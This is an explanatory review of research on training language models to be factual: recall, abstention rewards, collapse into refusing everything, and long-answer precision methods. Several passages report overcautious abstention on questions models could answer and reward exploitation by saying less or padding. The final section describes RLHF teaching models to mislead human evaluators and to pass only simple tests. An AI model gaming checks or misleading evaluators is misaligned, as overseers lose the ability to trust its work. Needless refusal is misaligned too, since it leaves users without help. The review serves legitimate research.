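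On a multiple-choice test of such codes, V3 scored 54.1% and R1 scored 77.8%. The researchers then told both models to recall where each code belongs in the hierarchy and to consider every option. V3's score rose to 71.7% and R1's to 79.2%. The prompt closed more than two-thirds of the gap between the models, so V3 must have stored much of the necessary knowledge. On PopQA, a similar prompt raised both models to 56.9%, V3 from 43.0% and R1 from 51.3%.

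R1 kept an advantage when the path through the hierarchy was long. In another test, the models had to name the closest category that two items share. For softball leagues and mixed martial arts leagues, this is sports leagues, one step up from each, so the path between them has two steps. V3 recalled two-step paths better, scoring 0.083 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but R1 was ahead by 0.054 when the path had six steps. A smaller test with patent codes showed the same reversal.

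V3 and R1 differ in more than reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Models based on Qwen2.5-32B provide some further evidence. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 48.2% on the medical codes, while a version trained to imitate R1's written reasoning scored 37.5%, about the same as the ordinary assistant version. The researchers read 40 of this second version's wrong answers. In 80% of them, it used words like "wait" as if it were reconsidering, but never changed its first choice. Learning to imitate written reasoning apparently did not teach the model to search its own knowledge.

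### False facts along the way

Rewarding correct final answers doesn't always improve the reasoning that leads to them. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, the trained model often just gave the right answer sooner. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, its reasoning went through Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before reaching the correct answer, Mexico. The reward then reinforces the whole response, including the wrong guesses.

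Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to reason about factual questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They took false statements from responses that ended in a correct answer and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After training on these responses, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training data, the increase was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in the same response made almost no difference.

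Reinforcement learning can therefore add information to a model's weights, but the information comes from the model's own writing and may be false. Choosing a false statement from a list differs from producing it unaided, but the models also became more likely to write these statements when given the original question. The training raised TriviaQA accuracy by a modest average of 3.22 points.

The models memorized false statements most strongly on the hardest questions, the kind that contributed most to the gains in *Beyond Reasoning*. The models in that study answered without reasoning, so they had no intermediate claims to memorize. When models do reason, training on hard questions may need a reward that also checks the facts in their reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that after a false statement had earned a reward, the probability that the model would abstain when asked about it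 fell by 7.23% on average.

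## Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a model has never learned a fact, rewarding correct answers does little because the model almost never produces one, but feedback can still teach it to say "I don't know". The developer sets rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Together, these determine the minimum probability of being right at which the model should answer.

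### How sure a model should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns r. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Answering pays better than abstaining when this is more than r. Rearranging gives

p > (r + λ) / (1 + λ)

When abstaining earns nothing (r = 0), the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty for errors (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 75% when λ = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by answering when λ = 1 and loses 0.6 when λ = 3. Researchers call the policy of answering only above the threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

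The confidence above which a model should answer rather than abstain depends only on the gaps between the three rewards. This threshold is the gap between abstaining and a wrong answer, divided by the gap between a right and a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so the threshold was 60% when abstaining scored 0 and zero when abstaining also scored −3. The model learned to abstain in the first case and guess in the second, which is consistent with these thresholds.

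The rule describes an ideal test-taker with a fixed chance of being right. Training can raise that chance, and it changes a model in small steps that may never reach the ideal behavior.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist because most tests in effect use λ = 0 and r = 0, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an error. A model that guesses when unsure will then outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know", and developers optimize their models for such tests. Pretraining would produce some false statements anyway, because a model can't always distinguish them from facts, but the scoring helps explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

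Santosh Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. Kalai and his co-authors want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They think adding separate hallucination tests will not be enough while those benchmarks still reward guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about this work, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA. The last three columns show scores under the three penalties above, in points per 100 questions.

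| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order.

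With λ = 1, both models score below zero, which is what a model would get by abstaining on every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models in one 2025 evaluation also scored below zero with this penalty. Negative scores are useful information on a test, but in training they mean that a model can improve its score by no longer answering at all.

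### TruthRL: a separate reward for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the λ = 1 scheme as a training reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they trained other copies with a two-valued reward, which gave −1 for abstaining as well as for wrong answers. They tested the models with and without retrieved documents in the prompt, on CRAG, NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts.

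| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, with documents | No training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, from memory | No training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
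| | Two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | No training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Two-valued | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, which explains the abstention rates. Under the two-valued reward, wrong answers and abstentions get the same score, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those. If the group also has a right answer, the abstentions score below average, so training can only discourage abstention. Under the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above average whenever its group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

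The three-valued reward raised accuracy along with abstention in only one of the four cases, Llama with documents. There, the share of wrong answers fell by 35.3 points and right answers rose by 6.7, so about a fifth of that drop came from getting more questions right. When Llama answered from memory, wrong answers fell by 32.6 points but right answers also fell slightly, so the drop in errors came entirely from abstaining more. We would expect this if Llama lacked many of the facts, since a reward can't supply missing facts the way documents can. In all four cases, the two-valued reward produced the most right answers.

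Still, the trained models did not abstain at random. R-Tuning, a supervised method, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 samples. When answering from memory, Llama abstained about as often after R-Tuning (46.6% of the time) as after TruthRL, but only 19.9% of its responses were right, compared with 31.0% after TruthRL. The difference was much larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that neither method trained on. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of them, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

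Wei and colleagues also tried penalizing and rewarding abstention. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points but also lowered right answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers the model gave up in that last step would have been right. This fits the rule well, because the model should have given up answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

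Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance. But their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts abstentions as zero, which favors that choice. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, and the one trained with zero would score 49.2. The best reward depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the user.

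### How models end up refusing everything

Some training runs make a model abstain far more often than the threshold warrants. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent, a model that looks up information in several steps before answering. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. With no reward for abstaining, the agent answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, answering was still the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 5%, but the agent abstained on 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly.

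The researchers attribute this to refusing being much easier than searching. The way GRPO normalizes rewards probably contributed too. In a group of eight with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention's adjusted score is about +2.6 whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Until the agent starts finding right answers, a small reward for abstaining therefore pushes it toward refusal as strongly as a large one.

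Agents first trained to search on 5,000 examples from a stronger model did not collapse. They refused 23.9% of the questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.2, and only 44.1% even when it was 0.8. Their groups presumably contained enough right answers to compete with the abstentions.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when models answered NQ questions from memory. Most of the answer groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Each of these groups favored abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it had much chance to practice recalling facts. The researchers call this the abstention trap. With the TruthRL reward and a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on everything. Every answer in a group then had the same score, so learning stopped.

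A penalty for drifting from the starting model might seem to prevent this. Che and colleagues showed in August 2026 that it can fail. In their simplest case, the model answers with probability a = σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts. The change in v at each step is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [gain from answering − β(v − v₀)]

The gain is the expected score from answering, (1 + λ)p − λ. The term with β comes from the KL penalty, which pulls v back toward its starting value v₀. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model stops answering, the penalty that should counteract this therefore also weakens.

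If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, since the model would learn to answer the questions above the threshold and decline the rest. In a network, though, training the model to abstain on hard questions also pushes it toward abstaining on easy ones. According to the analysis, collapse happens only if questions share parameters in this way, abstention is a separate action, and the average chance of a right answer across the questions is below the threshold.

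They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions outside the training set fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so training on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

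In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and started again only after more than 6,000. A developer could easily miss such a collapse, because the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can change the threshold. Once a model abstains nearly all the time, a group rarely contains more than one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the score for a right answer as large as the penalty for a wrong one, whatever λ is. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but training now encourages it to answer whenever that chance is above 50%, as if λ were 1. TruthRL used λ = 1, so this distortion did not affect it. Its training questions may also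 have been easy enough, especially with documents, that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

Experiments with medical exam questions fit the condition about average accuracy. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with λ = 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, the threshold is 25%. A blind guess among four options meets that threshold, so abstaining had no advantage, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, the threshold is 65%. Granite-3.3-2B, which had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training, abstained on all of them. Qwen3-4B, which had started just above the threshold at 67.5%, abstained on 41%. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the questions, but its right answers also fell, to 48%. The test had only about 100 questions, so these percentages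 are rough.

On open-ended math problems in the same study, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward. After training, it never abstained.

### Improving before the answers stop

A model that at first loses points by answering can avoid collapse if it becomes more accurate before it stops answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) showed this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and GSM8K. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. The model was initially right on 70.1% of the questions it answered, so answering lost points on average when λ was above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

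With a penalty 1.25 times the break-even value, the threshold was 75%, so answering lost points on average when training began. But within 40 steps, the model's accuracy on the problems it answered rose above 75%, and after 100 steps it still answered 94% of the test problems. With a penalty four times the break-even value, the threshold was 90%. Accuracy reached only 77–80% before the model began abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

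Accuracy rose to 79% in runs with a small penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained, so most of the rise here didn't come from declining hard problems, which can also make a model look more accurate. However, the result just above the break-even point comes from a single run, and these experiments left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The effect of feedback on factual questions depends on how much practice can raise p, the probability that the model answers correctly. Practice improves arithmetic and can improve the recall of stored facts. If the model never stored a fact, practice can't raise p above any reasonable threshold for answering, so abstaining should score better than guessing on those questions.

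KARL gives the model time to improve. Its reward depends on whether the model got a question right at least once in the current group of attempts. If it did, right answers score 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both score -1. If it did not, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers score -1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with no right answer don't train the model to abstain. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's reward.

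The table shows the results on NQ. The row for preference pairs is for RLKF, which samples the model's answers before training to estimate which questions it can answer correctly, then uses DPO to train it when to answer and when to abstain.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
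| Preference pairs | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 43.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than training on the preference pairs. The pairs reflect what the model could answer before training, whereas KARL checks what the model can answer again with every group. The mixture in the first stage was also necessary: when Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers in that stage, Llama completely stopped abstaining, and the second stage did not bring abstention back. KARL's share of right answers was still 11 to 14 points lower than that of the models that always answered.

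Zhang, Fan and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining by question. They first estimated the agent's success rate p on each training question, then set the reward at 1 − p^0.2 in their best version. On a question with a 5% success rate, abstaining earns 0.45 and is clearly the better choice. At 50% it earns 0.13, so the agent should try to answer. They lowered the reward whenever a batch contained more refusals than expected. An agent trained this way without the search examples refused 24.6% of the test questions and got 45.9% right, whereas a fixed reward of 0.05 had led it to refuse nearly everything.

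### Four possible outcomes

The abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts responses by whether the model can solve the problem and whether it tries.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Model can solve it | Appropriate answer | Overcautious |
| Model can't solve it | Overconfident | Appropriate abstention |

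Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use basic arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. They counted a puzzle as solvable if the model got it right in more than half its attempts. When the instructions encouraged Qwen3-32B to admit defeat, 20% of its responses were overconfident, 3.4% were overcautious, and the other 76.6% were one of the two appropriate outcomes.

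The model declined less accurately as the puzzles got harder, which the averages don't show. On the easiest puzzles, it declined all those it couldn't solve and none that it could. On the hardest, it declined only about 30% of those it couldn't solve, and also declined about 10% of those it could. It could also solve fewer of the harder puzzles, so there were more it should have declined.

The 50% cutoff matches the threshold for λ = 1. A puzzle the model solves 40% of the time counts as unsolvable, although eight attempts would include at least one right answer 98% of the time. Declining that puzzle is sensible when the model has one attempt and a wrong answer would do serious harm, but the puzzle is still a good candidate for training the model to solve.

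Guan and colleagues then trained smaller models with the TruthRL reward. The reward alone cut Qwen3-8B's refusals from 13.9% of responses to 0.5%. The researchers fixed this by turning failed attempts into extra training examples, in which the model stops before the final answer, says it can't solve the puzzle and summarizes what it tried. With these examples, the model refused 37.2% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from about 26% before training to 2%. Almost all of the fall in errors was suppression, but accuracy still rose slightly, from 59.7% to 61.0%.

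The behavior carried over to Sudoku, which the model had not been trained on. Its refusals rose from 10.6% to 36.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 46%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, lost 5.9 points of accuracy on Sudoku. When the models were instead given supervised training on a fixed set of right answers and valid refusals, both refused more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

### When abstention hides knowledge

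Training a model to say "I don't know" is the right fix if it has no realistic way to produce the answer, for example when it is asked for the birthplace of a painter who never appeared in its training data. The user then knows to look elsewhere, and a system with a search tool can respond by retrieving a document.

When a model has stored a fact but can't easily recall it, abstaining prevents an error but also withholds an answer the model could have given. In the WikiProfile experiments, GPT-5 could answer questions about 21.5% of the facts only after reasoning. If it had learned to abstain whenever it couldn't answer immediately, it would have answered none of these questions.

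The KARL results give a rough idea of how often the TruthRL reward can lead a model to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer. On NQ, Qwen trained with that reward attempted only 17.0% of the questions, while the version rewarded only for right answers got 37.0% right. So on at least 20% of all questions, the first version abstained and the second was correct. The same calculation for Llama gives at least 9.9%. Some of those correct answers were surely lucky guesses, since the versions that always answered were also wrong very often. But practice at recalling facts improved accuracy in other experiments, so the models trained with the TruthRL reward probably abstained on at least some questions they could have learned to answer.

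Before rewarding abstention, a developer can check whether the model knows answers it fails to recall by sampling many answers, letting the model reason, or using the passage test from WikiProfile. If these methods produce the right answers, it makes sense to train recall first and abstention afterward. After training, the developer can force the model to answer the questions it declines to see whether it still knows the answers. The collapsed model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had clearly not forgotten them.

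Hidden knowledge may also affect some users more than others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that models tend to do worse on questions about minority cultures and in less common languages, so rewards based on past success could lead a model to refuse these questions more often. Refusing is still safer than inventing an answer, but people who ask these questions would get less help.

Che and colleagues propose keeping the answers available by having the model always answer during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward for this report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when c equals the chance of being right. Used alone, this reward would favor a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence, which averages 1, over one that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately, which averages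 0.79. The researchers therefore add 2 points for a right answer, which raises the second model's average to 1.39 and leaves the first at 1.

With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. A probe read the confidence from the model's internal states, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could state it reliably in words. The system abstains only after training, when a developer sets the minimum confidence for giving an answer. With the same model, a medical service could require 95% confidence and a trivia game 30%.

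## Long answers and the errors that raters miss

A model asked a short factual question can answer or abstain. When it writes a biography, it also chooses which facts to mention. It can skip a birth date it is unsure of and name a famous film instead, and most readers won't notice the gap. Feedback can therefore make a long answer more accurate without improving the model's recall of any particular fact.

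### Right and wrong claims, counted separately

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters to make fewer false claims in long answers, and later methods build on their approach. The team had a language model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 then split each text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".

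The researchers scored the claims in two ways. In the first, a small fact-checking model checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article, and an answer's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. The second method used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. An answer's score was the average of its claims' scores.

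The second score measures confidence about a topic more than the truth of a claim, because it never compares the claim with the most common answer. If Llama gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 in 19 of 20 attempts, the false claim that he was born in 1951 still scores 95%. Training on this score favors answers that stick to subjects the model is sure about.

The researchers paired every two answers to the same prompt and preferred the one with the higher score. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, minus any ties. They trained on these pairs with DPO and tested the models on people and medical conditions outside the training set. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

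| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

On biographies, both kinds of DPO cut about three wrong claims per answer. With the Wikipedia score, the model also made about five more correct claims. With the confidence score, it made about one fewer correct claim, so errors fell because the model said less. The percentage of correct claims doesn't show this difference because it rose in both cases, from 70% to 90% with the Wikipedia score and to 85% with the confidence score.

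Correct claims rose much less for Llama-1-7B, from 13.8 to 14.8 per biography, although wrong claims fell from 12.2 to 3.8. Human fact-checkers also found that the share of correct facts in that model's biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so the training did more than exploit the automatic checker.

The additional correct claims can't have come from the training data, which covered other people. Either the models recalled more, or they selected facts to which they already assigned high confidence. Tian and colleagues noticed that the trained models wrote simpler, more direct sentences and sometimes listed true facts out of chronological order, as a model might if it had learned to select facts it was likely to get right.

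In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on biographies also helps with other kinds of questions. They trained two Llama models on pairs of celebrity biographies with five preference algorithms. Most of the algorithms made Llama 3 8B more accurate on new biographies, but its accuracy barely rose on open-ended questions about other subjects, and it fell on short factual questions and on questions with false premises. In a Llama 2 model, DPO training changed only about a third as many word choices on the open-ended questions as on biographies. The models seem to have learned mostly how to write safer biographies, since better recall should also have helped with other questions. Adding pairs about single facts that a model sometimes got right improved results slightly, by 3.45% on average.

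### Helpful answers with more errors

Ordinary preference training tends to make long answers longer, and the added claims are often false. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FLAME* with Llama-2 70B. They took a version fine-tuned on human-written answers and applied DPO with preference pairs that reflected only how well each answer followed the instruction. Correct claims per biography rose by 3.5 and false claims by 8.2, so about 70% of the added claims were false.

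Their own method, FLAME, treats requests for facts differently from requests such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The model itself identifies the factual requests and writes several answers to each. A checker with access to retrieved documents then calculates the share of correct claims in each answer. The answer with the highest share becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The researchers discarded pairs whose two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, then mixed the remaining pairs with ordinary preference pairs.

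FLAME also changes the supervised stage, training the model on its own answers to factual instructions so that it does not learn to state unfamiliar facts. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for biographies and for the factual instructions in AlpacaEval, a general test of assistants.

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | AlpacaEval: right | AlpacaEval: wrong |
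|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| The same, then DPO for instructions | 24.6 | 35.0 | 22.9 | 34.6 |
| The same, then DPO for facts | 19.8 | 23.9 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 |

When DPO rewarded only facts, the biographies lost 1.3 correct claims and 2.9 wrong ones, so it mostly suppressed claims. FLAME produced more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than ordinary DPO. But FLAME's supervised model had made 19.9 correct and 19.5 wrong claims per biography before the DPO stage, so DPO still added more wrong claims than correct ones. FLAME mainly limited the damage from training for helpfulness. In one example, an ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography, with many false claims, of a little-known actress, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

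In a pilot experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues tried to supply the missing facts through the preferred answers. They had the model write biographies both with retrieved documents and from memory, and used the ones written with documents as the preferred answers. These were much more accurate, yet after training, wrong claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography and right claims fell from 14.4 to 12.7. The model apparently learned the detailed style of the preferred answers without learning enough facts to write that way accurately.

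### Rewards for precision and detail

Reinforcement learning on long answers needs a single reward for many claims. The obvious choice is precision, S/T, where T is the number of claims and S is the number that a checker finds support for. If the model adds a claim with a probability p of being right, the expected precision becomes

(S + p) / (T + 1)

This is higher than S/T only if p is greater than S/T. Scoring on precision alone therefore rewards leaving out every claim that is less certain than the average. Each omission raises the average, so more claims fall below it, and the highest-scoring answer contains only the most certain claim.

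*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that models can exploit precision this way. It also notes that rewarding detail as well can lead to long, accurate answers that have little to do with the question. Its reward therefore has three terms:

S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance

The second term rewards each additional supported claim, and another model judges relevance. The weights a and b set how much these terms count. Suppose 16 of 20 claims have support and the model is considering another with a 60% chance of being right. Adding it lowers the first term by about 0.007 on average and raises log(1 + S) by about 0.034, so the claim is worth adding if a is above roughly 0.21. The developer's choice of a therefore determines how much doubtful detail the model includes.

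*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a binary reward that penalizes an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims avoids the penalty 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36%. Such a reward strongly favors short answers unless something else, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keeps answers long.

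Counting supported claims also doesn't show whether an answer includes the important ones. A biography of Einstein could score well by listing 20 true facts about his addresses. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures coverage, the share of important facts that an answer includes, using a list of facts drawn from retrieved documents. Some recent training methods reward something similar. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance and penalizes excessive length, and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a rubric for each question that lists what the answer should contain.

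### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproduction of five training methods, including FLAME and the three-term reward. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. In its original 70-billion-parameter setup, FLAME improved the accuracy of biographies, as its paper had reported, but made answers less helpful. A judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinary DPO model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

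The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and checked the claims in its biographies against web searches.

| Method | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% |
| Three-term reward | 10.1 | 15.3 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.2 | 37.4% |

FAITH, a method whose training data contained very short answers, had the highest precision because it cut most biographies to almost nothing. FLAME made fewer unsupported claims but also fewer supported ones, and its precision did not improve. After the researchers removed off-topic claims, the three-term reward slightly improved a combined measure of precision and detail, from 0.325 to 0.342. Apart from FAITH's, this was the only statistically significant gain on long answers.

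These results are weaker evidence against the methods than the table suggests. The researchers trained each method once, with a small add-on to the weights and less training than the originals. The run that tried to reproduce the three-term reward in its own setup ran for a tenth of the published steps. Many "unsupported" claims may also be true. Where two human checkers agreed on a claim, the automatic checker was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

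Amatya and colleagues also argue that the model exploited the three-term reward by adding true but irrelevant claims. The reward did rise with the number of such claims, and 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one. But the share was about 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote long answers, so there is little sign that this reward made the padding worse. The reproduction provides stronger support for reporting claim counts, since precision alone ranked FAITH first.

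### When the preferred answer is false

The methods described so far get their preferences from a fact-checker, whereas ordinary preference data records which answer a person liked. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a rater might prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO would then train the model to make the false answer more likely.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer in an existing preference dataset as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO reverses the preference. The researchers also had a model insert two or three errors into correct answers to create more pairs with a clear difference in accuracy.

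F-DPO then changes the loss for pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual. If m is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( β × (m − λ) )

All other pairs omit λ and use ordinary DPO, which pushes less as m grows. With λ = 100, the value the researchers recommend, the push stays strong until m approaches 100, so factual differences dominate training.

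The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and counting scores below 5 as hallucinations. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which is consistent with the concern about misleading preferences. F-DPO reduced the rate below that of the starting model for six of the seven. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%.

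It is hard to tell how much of this drop came from more accurate answers, because the paper reports scores for whole answers and no claim counts. The average helpfulness score for Qwen3-8B rose from 4.76 to 7.07 on the same test set, so the model did not simply say less. But GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, and it did not grade factuality on accuracy alone. When an ordinary DPO model agreed to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer a 1 for factuality because it promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model's refusal received a 9. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better refusals of harmful requests.

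On AlpacaEval, the gains mostly disappeared, and Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most of the starting models had rates of about 2%, which left little room for improvement. A multiple-choice test gives cleaner evidence because a model can't raise its score by writing less. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, F-DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Better preferences should be able to fix this kind of failure, since a model's training data usually contains both the misconception and the truth.

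### Wrong answers that convince people

F-DPO works only if the checker can find the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examines what happens when people judge answers that are hard to check.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience, and paid them more for correct judgments.

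The researchers used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter models on three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

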